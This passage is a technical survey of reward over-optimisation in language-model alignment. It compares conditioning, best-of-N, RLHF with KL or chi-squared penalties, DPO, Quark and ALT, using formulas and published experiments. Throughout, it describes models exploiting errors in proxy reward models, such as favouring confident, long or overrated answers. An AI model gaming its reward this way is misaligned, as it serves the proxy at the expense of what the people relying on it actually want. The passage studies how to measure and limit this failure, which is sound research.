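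If 1% of responses have the requested value, conditioning on it makes no response more than 100 times as common, so the divergence is at most $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. The divergence reaches this limit if every response has one definite label, and is lower if the labels are noisy.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar cap. A response can be selected only if it is among the N samples, so its probability grows by at most a factor of N. Researchers have long calculated the KL divergence with the formula $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which gives 3.6 nats for best-of-100. Many papers had assumed this value was exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper limit. If a model has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large N becomes.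 The formula is accurate when the samples are almost certain to differ from one another, which is usually the case for long responses.

RLHF has no such cap that holds for every $\beta$. To compare the methods, suppose the proxy score is the sum of true quality and an error, which are independent and normally distributed under the reference model, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The RLHF optimum then has a mean score of $2/\beta$ and a KL divergence of $1/\beta^2$.

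| Method | Largest factor for any response | KL from the reference model (nats) | Mean proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the top 1% of scores | 100 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | No limit | 1 | 2 |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | No limit | 4 | 4 |
| RLHF, β = 0.25 | No limit | 16 | 8 |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | No limit | 100 | 20 |

At a similar KL divergence, RLHF gets a slightly higher score than conditioning, because its optimum by definition has the highest expected score for its KL divergence. However, a developer can keep lowering $\beta$, whereas conditioning on a fixed label cannot go past the cap.

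Exact conditioning on a value that 1% of responses have can make any response at most 100 times as likely. This cap is a stronger guarantee than the 4.6-nat limit on KL divergence that it implies. If the reference model gives a disastrous response once in a million samples, conditioning can raise this to at most once in ten thousand. A 4.6-nat limit on KL divergence alone would allow the disastrous response to make up 38% of the output.

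The cap is weaker for real requests, for two reasons. First, it depends on $P(a\mid x)$ for the individual prompt. If 1% of responses overall have the requested value, the share may be 2% on half the prompts and 0.01% on the harder half. The cap then averages 6.6 nats and reaches 9.2 on the harder prompts. Second, requests usually fix several attributes at once. If five independent attributes each have the requested value in 20% of responses, only 0.03% of responses have all five, which raises the cap to 8 nats.

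### Repeated rounds and imperfect models

The factors can multiply if a model is trained on its own conditioned output and then conditioned again. Suppose that in each round the current model's samples are relabelled, the top 1% are marked, and the model is trained on those. After three rounds, a response's probability can have risen by a factor of up to $100^3$, or a million, and the limit on the KL divergence is 13.8 nats. But if the label's meaning stays fixed and each response has only one value, rounds after the first change nothing, because every response already has the requested value.

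Noisy labels with a fixed meaning lie in between. After $k$ exact rounds, each starting from the last round's model, the distribution is proportional to $P(y\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,y)^k$. This is the RLHF optimum for the reward $\log P(a\mid x,y)$ at $\beta=1/k$, so each further round has the same effect as weakening the RLHF penalty. In the SteerLM 2.0 example, the good response A had a 0.56 chance of the top label and the overrated response C had 0.80, while A was six times as common. Five rounds would make C about as common as A, and ten would give C about 86% of the output. SteerLM 2.0 avoids this because its iterations keep the original target.

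The cap may not hold for a learned model. Supervised training lowers the divergence between the exact conditional and the model, averaged over all labels. Suppose this average falls to 0.05 nats. A label on 1% of the data has only 1% of the weight in the average, so the divergence for that label could be as high as 5 nats. In the worst case, the model could then put 99% of its probability for that label on responses that the exact conditional never gives. Most models will do far better, but the proof does not rule this out. If no response in the data has a given combination of values, the exact conditional does not exist, and the output depends entirely on how the network generalises.

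### When a high score means high quality

A limit on optimisation pressure is not yet a guarantee of quality, because the requested responses may owe their scores to error. Write $S=V+X$, where $S$ is the proxy score, $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. If quality and error are independent and normal with mean 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid S=s]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}\,s$$

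With equal variances, as in the table above, a score of 4 implies an expected quality of 2. The other half of the score is error, but expected quality still rises with the score. RLHF at $\beta=0.1$ would have a mean quality of 10, and over-optimisation would never occur.

The result changes completely if large errors are more common. Suppose quality is still normal with variance 1, but the error follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution looks normal in the middle, but the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls only as $1/t^3$.

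| Proxy score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

The Student-t error also has a larger variance, 3 instead of 1, but this explains only part of the gap. A normal error with a variance of 3 would still give an expected quality of 2.5 at a score of 10.

A score of 10 could come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or from an average response and an error of 10. If errors are normal, the even split is tens of billions of times more likely, because two moderately rare events are together far more probable than one extreme event. The even split is about 20,000 times less likely if errors follow a Student-t distribution. Expected quality in that case peaks at about 1 for scores slightly above 3, then falls back towards the average as scores rise further.

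The cap on optimisation pressure holds throughout. About one response in 900 scores 10 or more in this example, so requesting such a score moves the model 6.8 nats from the reference model and makes no response more than about 900 times as likely. The resulting responses have an average quality of 0.3, only slightly above the reference model's 0.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several such cases in which only the candidates with the highest proxy scores are kept. If quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed, the average quality of the selected candidates rises and then levels off as selection becomes stricter, so further selection has no benefit but does no harm. If the error follows a power law instead, average quality rises, then drops sharply and returns to the average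 for all candidates. If quality has a much thicker tail than the error, the proxy remains an excellent guide to quality even among the very highest scores.

From the power-law case they draw a rough warning that, when a proxy's correlation with quality is $\rho$, selecting a smaller share than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may be unsafe. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of human judgement come close to that. The warning applies to heavy-tailed errors, and much stricter selection is safe when errors are normally distributed.

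### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty protects RLHF against errors in its reward, and whether conditioning protects against them too. Their answer depends on whether the error has a heavy or light tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$, and a light tail otherwise.

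| Form of optimisation | Assumptions | What happens to quality |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence close to zero | Heavy-tailed error, light-tailed quality | Some models reach any proxy score with quality no higher than the reference model's |
| KL penalty, as β falls to zero | Light-tailed error and quality, independent of each other; quality has no maximum | Grows without limit |
| Conditioning on a score above $t$, as $t$ rises | Independent; error has a well-behaved heavy tail; the tail of quality is thinner by more than a factor of $t$ | Returns to the reference model's average |
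| Conditioning on a score above $t$, as $t$ rises | Independent; the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential; quality has no maximum | Grows without limit |

The result on KL divergence is the most surprising, and its proof is simple. It constructs a model that matches the reference model almost all the time and occasionally produces a response with an enormous error. With the Student-t error, a model that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its responses raises its mean score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Producing errors above a million in one response out of 100,000 raises the mean just as much, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. As the errors grow, the model needs them less often, and this reduces the divergence by more than their greater rarity under the reference model increases it, so the divergence can be as close to zero as desired. With a normal error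 of the same variance, raising the mean error by 15 requires a divergence of at least 37.5 nats.

RLHF could produce these models, but training may never reach them. Kwa and colleagues note that they are one family of high-scoring models among others, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With an unbounded heavy-tailed reward, the exponential solution does not exist, because its normalising constant $Z_\beta(x)$ is infinite.

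Conditioning handles this exploit better. The model with rare errors above 1,000 makes those responses about nine million times as common as before. Conditioning exactly on a value held by 1% of responses could never increase them that much. But the theorem on conditioning shows that it can still fail, because requesting ever higher scores eventually leads back to average quality, as in the Student-t example.

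Existing attribute scales offer some protection because they stop at 4 or 9, so a user cannot keep asking for higher scores. The top label covers all scores above some threshold, and the protection depends on where that threshold is. In the Student-t example, a top label that starts at a score of 3 still gives a real improvement, while one that starts at 10 gives almost no improvement. Kwa and colleagues also note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but they warn that bounding a reward can distort it when extreme values matter, as in a share-trading program.

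Kwa and colleagues examined whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They looked at both models' scores for 30,000 random token sequences, and at Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama text looked roughly normal, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

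They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary text. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Still, heavy-tailed errors seem a weak explanation for the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

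### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the missing explanation is dependence between error and quality. Their guarantees for light-tailed errors assume the two are independent, and response C shows why that assumption is doubtful. It scores well because it is confident and long, and those same features make a wrong answer more harmful.

The assumption is hard to weaken. Requiring only that the error average zero at every level of quality is not enough, as a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows. In it, quality is normally distributed, and the error is normal with variance 4 for responses of quality between −1 and 1 and zero for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of expected quality as the score rises, but direct calculation gives 1, because the best of the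 middling responses need the smallest error to reach a given score. With either limit, quality stops improving even though the error is light-tailed and unbiased.

Stricter selection on the score can make expected quality fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which this happens even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality. The error has a thicker tail for worse responses, so extreme scores come mostly from the worst responses.

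Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption in two specific families of distributions. In one, quality and error are jointly normal with variances $v$ and $e$ and covariance $c$. Expected quality for scores above a high threshold $m$ is then approximately

$$\frac{v+c}{v+e+2c}\,m$$

With $v=e=1$ and $c=0$ this is $m/2$, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. Without that assumption the slope can be negative, but only if the score was negatively correlated with quality from the start. Jointly normal errors therefore cannot produce the typical pattern of over-optimisation, in which quality first improves and then declines.

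In their other family, quality is exponentially distributed, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when quality is low. As the threshold rises, expected quality falls below the average, to its minimum of zero. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so heavy tails are not the only danger sign. The two families show that dependence between quality and error matters, but they do not establish a general theorem, and neither represents a measured reward model.

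### Why a KL penalty is weak

A cap on every response cannot guarantee quality, but it does limit how much less accurate a reward model can be on a new model's responses. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty does not limit the right quantity for this purpose. They recommend penalising the chi-squared divergence as well:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\right],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+2D_{\chi^2}$$

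The chi-squared divergence depends on the average factor by which responses have become more common, while the KL divergence depends on the average logarithm of that factor. A response that has become a million times as common contributes a million to the first average but only 13.8 to the second.

Let $C$ be the average factor and $\varepsilon$ the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the new model's responses is at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. An exact request for a value held by 1% of responses has $C\le 100$, so the average error is at most $10\varepsilon$. In the normal example, RLHF at $\beta=0.5$ has a lower KL divergence than that request (4 nats against 4.6), but its average factor is $e^8$, or about 3,000, so the bound is about $55\varepsilon$. Exact conditioning thus limits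 the quantity that Huang and colleagues want to penalise, although an error of $10\varepsilon$ may still ruin the result.

The χPO method changes one term in the loss of direct preference optimisation. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the optimum under a combined chi-squared and KL penalty multiplies any response's probability by at most about $1+R/\beta$, whereas a KL penalty alone can allow a factor of about $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, these factors are 11 and about 22,000.

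Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has four possible responses. A decent response has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference model's output. A good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0 are both very rare, and the fourth is common and worthless. If people compare 100 pairs of sampled responses, and the two rare responses each have a probability of 0.5%, neither appears in any pair about 13% of the time. Suppose that the reward model then mistakes the bad response for the good one. Filling in their formulas with $\beta=0.1$ gives these results:

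| Method | Share of the bad response | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty | 60% | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared and KL penalty | 3% | 0.47 |
| Conditioning on an estimated reward of 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Conditioning on an estimated reward of 0.5 | 0% | 0.50 |

The rows on conditioning extend the example and show that the result depends heavily on which estimated reward is requested. Requesting the highest value is the worst option in the table, since it makes the bad response 200 times as common, an increase within the formula's cap. The best option is to request the second-highest value. The χPO penalty achieves almost the same result and doesn't require knowing which label to trust.

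Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does about as well as any model whose responses the reference data cover adequately, assuming that preferences follow the logistic model used to train reward models and that the network can represent the optimal solution. The guarantee does not extend to the exact conditional model, because its optimisation pressure depends on how rare the requested label is rather than on how much evidence supports it.

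### How much reward a given KL divergence can buy

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* contains an exact formula for the best possible trade between reward and KL divergence. For any reward and any reference model, the RLHF optimum satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=\beta\Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)\Big)$$

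For responses A, B and C at $\beta=1$, the two divergences are 0.43 and 0.52 nats, which add up to the gain in mean reward, 0.95. If rewards are normally distributed, the formula implies that the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, as earlier experiments had approximately found. This proportionality need not hold for other distributions.

The paper uses the formula to test how close real methods come to the optimum on summaries of Reddit posts and safe answers to harmful prompts, with models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Best-of-N sampling, with N up to 10,000, came close to the theoretical limit throughout. PPO and GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, fell well short of it at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. The RLHF optimum is therefore an idealisation, like the exact conditional. A model trained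 with PPO may move far from the reference model for comparatively little reward, and the formulas cannot predict what effect that wasted movement has.

Reward errors affect the RLHF optimum exponentially. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, the response's weight relative to others rises by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$, 55 at $\beta=0.25$ and 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Under exact conditioning, overrating a response can raise $P(a\mid x,y)$ to at most 1, which caps the response's weight.

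The same paper includes a formula for the change in any other measure of the output, including true quality. Write $q$ for quality and $w$ for the factor by which a method makes each response more common. The change in mean quality is the covariance of $q$ and $w$ among the reference model's responses. For the exact conditional, $w=P(a\mid x,y)/P(a\mid x)$, and the covariance reduces to a simple difference:

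$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[q\mid x]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(q,\,P(a\mid x,y)\big)}{P(a\mid x)}$$

This is the average quality of reference responses with the label minus the average quality of all reference responses. In the original example, if A and C share the label 9, requesting it raises mean quality from 5.1 to 8.2, with a KL divergence of 0.7 nats from the reference model. If only C has that label, mean quality falls to 1 and the divergence is 3 nats. Developers can find out which case applies before training by asking people to rate a sample of the reference model's responses with the top label.

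## Controlled experiments on over-optimisation

The formulas for the two targets do not show how a real reward model errs on the responses it scores most highly. Measuring this with human raters would be expensive because it would take large samples at many levels of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the raters.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the work on InstructGPT as the gold reward model, treating its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and tracked both the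 proxy and gold scores.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", gives an idea of what goes wrong. These are some of the answers that best-of-N sampling selected with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
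| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples are enough to find the right answer, "sponge", but with a hundred samples "tornado" replaces it. "Pothole" then gets a higher gold score than "sponge", so the gold model is also flawed. Scores for single questions vary erratically like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

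Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. Two simple curves describe the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss (this $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

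Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak of the best-of-N curve at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. The curve returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Since the divergence grows only with $\log N$, a peak at N = 100 would put the return to the starting level at about five million samples per prompt, too many for most developers to generate. The PPO curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so PPO reaches that point after only about 2.7 times as many steps as the peak, and a developer who leaves it running can get there by accident.

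Larger reward models reduced $\beta$ smoothly. For PPO, one value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, so a larger one helped only by slowing the decline. With an invented $\alpha$ of 1, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak gold score from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to 20 nats and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

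### What the KL penalty did

As the theory predicts, the KL penalty raised PPO's proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score unchanged, so all of the extra proxy score was error. The penalty helped only by keeping the model from diverging further, which stopping the training early would also have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

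They attribute the decline in gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy would keep rewarding length far beyond the point where extra length helps. As discussed earlier, heavy-tailed errors seem a weak alternative explanation.

### What best-of-N implies for conditioning

The best-of-N results are more directly relevant to conditioning than the PPO results. Conditioning exactly on a label that only the top-scoring one in N responses carries is subject to the same cap as best-of-N sampling and favours the same responses. If best-of-N over-optimises a proxy, conditioning exactly on a sufficiently rare label should too. Conditioning on a label that a tenth of responses carry applies only about as much optimisation pressure as best-of-10, and most practical requests are probably this mild.

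A synthetic experiment also cannot measure any gap between the labels and what people actually want, because a model defines true quality. The gold and proxy models share an architecture and may share errors. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results in a second setting, where a model answers questions using web pages, but they did not repeat the whole experiment there.

### How far a given amount of data can take optimisation

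Gao and colleagues also got better gold scores with more comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not help. Unlike the effect of model size, the effect of data did not follow a clean formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one, with a new proof and a new gold-reward experiment. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true quality and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Then the average gain in quality satisfies

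$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof combines two upper bounds on the gain. For any $t>0$, a model within the divergence budget can gain at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and minimising over $t$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second bound comes from the data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the labels carry no information about any others. Even someone who knew the exact quality of these relevant responses could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of $n$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$.

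With 100,000 comparisons, $p$ at 1% and $\sigma$ at 1, the data limit the gain to 3.9, and a KL divergence above 7.6 nats cannot raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to only 4.5. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 0.7 nats each time that number doubles.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000, then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N. With the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The exact form is less certain, because $\log M$ explained 99.0% and did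 slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a language model against the proxies. They instead selected or reweighted samples from the reference model, which approximates the RLHF optimum but does not capture the extra divergence that PPO accumulates in practice.

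The upper limit on the gain is the most useful part for the comparison with conditioning, because it applies to any method of choosing responses that learns only from the comparisons. Given the earlier cap on the KL divergence of an exact request, asking for a label rarer than about one response in 2,000 in the example above cannot raise the limit. However, the proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of all others, while a real reward model generalises from one response to similar ones.

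The proof alone does not imply that quality will decline. If the proxy score were the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons, the expected quality of any selected response would equal its proxy score. More optimisation would then raise expected quality until it levelled off, but never lower it. When quality falls, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the reward model is giving some responses higher scores than its data justify.

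### Over-optimisation without reinforcement learning

Best-of-N sampling involves no reinforcement learning, but it doesn't train the language model either. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does train it, with a supervised loss on recorded pairs of responses:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

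The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score, and $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. DPO training does not sample from the language model. If the reinforcement learning loop caused over-optimisation, DPO should not over-optimise.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a quadratic and a hinge loss respectively. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and measured how often GPT-4 rated the resulting summaries better than those in the dataset.

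With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The PPO curve of Gao and colleagues fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. With a weak constraint on divergence, models performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the rest. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so long summaries were not the only cause.

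Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as a stand-in for true quality, which is less controlled than using a gold reward model that created the labels. They also could not plot proxy reward against gold reward as Gao and colleagues did, because these methods have no separate proxy. They computed how accurately each model's implicit reward classified preference pairs. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no discernible relation to the quality of the summaries, so the decline would be hard to notice from the training statistics.

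Their explanation starts with the fact that very different models can minimise the loss. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the data contain only two comparisons: one person preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, and another preferred $y_2$ to $y_1$. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally probable. A model can therefore minimise it by giving each of them 50%, or by giving each 1% and the other 98% to $y_3$, which nobody has rated. In a small simulated task with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

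Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning does not have this weakness. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ carry the same label, its loss $-\log\pi(y\mid x,v)$ averages 0.69 for the 50–50 model and 4.6 for the model that favours $y_3$, so training pulls the probability back to the rated responses. This protection comes from imitating recorded responses, and DPO lacks it although it is also supervised. Removing reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself prevent over-optimisation. Imitation also does not protect against errors in the labels, which best-of-N exploits even though it selects only from the reference model's own outputs.

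### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

The controlled experiments on conditioned models lack a gold reward model, but in some, the conditioned model and the models it is compared with share one scorer. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to plain conditioning. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and they put a token before each one to mark it as good or bad. To generate text, they put the good token first.

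They did this for three aims: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information and following the style guide for Python code. The rivals used the same scorers and the same amount of training:

- Filtering drops documents with low average scores and repeats the rest.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in low-scoring passages.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies the training signal from each passage by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is its score. Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting an estimate of the expected score.

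Samples from an ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Conditioning reduced this by a factor of 13, to 0.0011. A model can score low on toxicity because it no longer writes sensible English, so Korbak and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from GPT-3 to each model, assuming that a small model loses ability as it becomes less like a much better one. Conditioning gave the best combination of low toxicity and low divergence. For personal information and code style, no other method beat it on both measures. Filtering scored better on code style, but it lost the most ability of any method on both code style and personal information.

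The two regression methods reduced unwanted content only slightly, with a considerable loss of ability. A perfectly trained reward-weighted model has the distribution $p(y)\exp(R/\beta)$, the same form as the RLHF optimum. The experiment therefore compares that target with conditioning when both use supervised training on the same text. Both targets are legitimate in theory, so the difference probably comes from how well a network can learn each from finite data. Korbak and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, but left it out because it was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Without published numbers, it is hard to know whether better settings would have changed that.

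Other tests support the finding on ability. Conditioned models were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage and nearly matched them on a set of language-understanding tasks. They were worse at writing working code. Filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training on that task, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. The conditioned models also produced less diverse samples.

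The low toxicity is harder to interpret because the scorer that labelled the training text also graded the output. Every request used the same good token, so the experiment tested only one level of pressure from the label. Korbak and colleagues also applied pressure through the prompts by having another language model write new ones over ten rounds, based on those that had drawn the worst output so far. Conditioned models remained much more robust than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but their scores worsened with every round and had not levelled off by the end.

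SteerLM adds its labels only during fine-tuning, where conditioning worked less well. On personal information, the score for unwanted content fell to 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, but only to 0.0018 with labels in just the second half.

### Quark and ALT: conditioning with repeated sampling

Quark (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) conditions a language model on how its own samples rank. It scores the samples with a reward model, sorts them into equal-sized groups, or quantiles, and gives each group its own token. The model learns to produce each sample given its group's token, then generates new samples from the best group's token, and the cycle repeats. ALT follows the same procedure but replaces the special tokens with words such as "nontoxic" or "Excellent". *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) compared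 both methods with PPO.

One task was to train GPT-2 to continue text without toxic language. Google's Perspective API, which rates toxicity from 0 to 1, supplied the toxicity scores used in training and in the results below. Each model wrote 25 continuations of every prompt. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text, and lower values indicate more fluent text.

| Model | Average toxicity of the worst continuation | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
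|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark, original scores | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.5 |
| Quark, scored again in 2023 | 0.148 | 1.8% | 12.5 |
| ALT | 0.082 | 0.4% | 12.3 |

Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ALT reduced toxicity by 62% compared with PPO. This overstates the difference, because PPO's score comes from earlier work and Google keeps changing the Perspective API, which measures toxicity. The same Quark model scored 0.196 in its original evaluation and 0.148 when they scored it again. If PPO's score fell in the same proportion, it would be about 0.165, and ALT's would be about half that. ALT and Quark still did better than PPO on both toxicity and fluency.

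Abadal Lloret and colleagues report in their appendix what may be the clearest sign of over-optimisation in a conditioned model. On this task, they needed a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, like the one used in RLHF, to avoid producing a model that was hardly ever toxic but wrote gibberish. Repeated sampling is a likely reason. "Nontoxic" means the least toxic fifth of the samples collected so far, so the standard rises as the model improves. Increases in a response's probability can also compound over the sixteen rounds of training. They suspect that the starting point also mattered, because GPT-2 had no earlier fine-tuning and the task was loosely defined. They dropped the penalty for the other tasks and saw no comparable problem with ALT.

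The other comparison with PPO used a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Here GPT-4, an independent judge, also compared the summaries with those from PPO.

| Model | Reward model score | Perplexity under the fine-tuned model | Average length | Preferred to PPO by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 2.89 | 1.96 | 31 | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | 2.29 | 68 | – |
| Quark | 3.52 | 1.82 | 49 | 36% |
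| ALT | 3.58 | 2.20 | 46 | 50% |

In Abadal Lloret and colleagues' experiments, Quark scored higher than PPO on the reward model but did clearly worse when GPT-4 judged the summaries. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, and PPO's summaries were longer than Quark's, but length cannot fully explain the result, because ALT's summaries were shorter than Quark's and did as well as PPO's. Quark also had the lowest perplexity in the table, so staying close to the reference model, at least by this measure, did not guarantee good summaries.

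This does not establish over-optimisation in the strict sense, because GPT-4 did not compare Quark with the fine-tuned model. Quark may have improved on that model, but by less than PPO did. Abadal Lloret and colleagues also used their own adaptation of Quark, which ranked samples separately for each prompt.

The ALT paper presents the method as matching PPO with about a fifth of the data, measured in prompts. ALT used 19,000 prompts and PPO used 116,000. But ALT sampled 96 summaries per prompt, or about two million over ten rounds, so the saving in computation is less clear.

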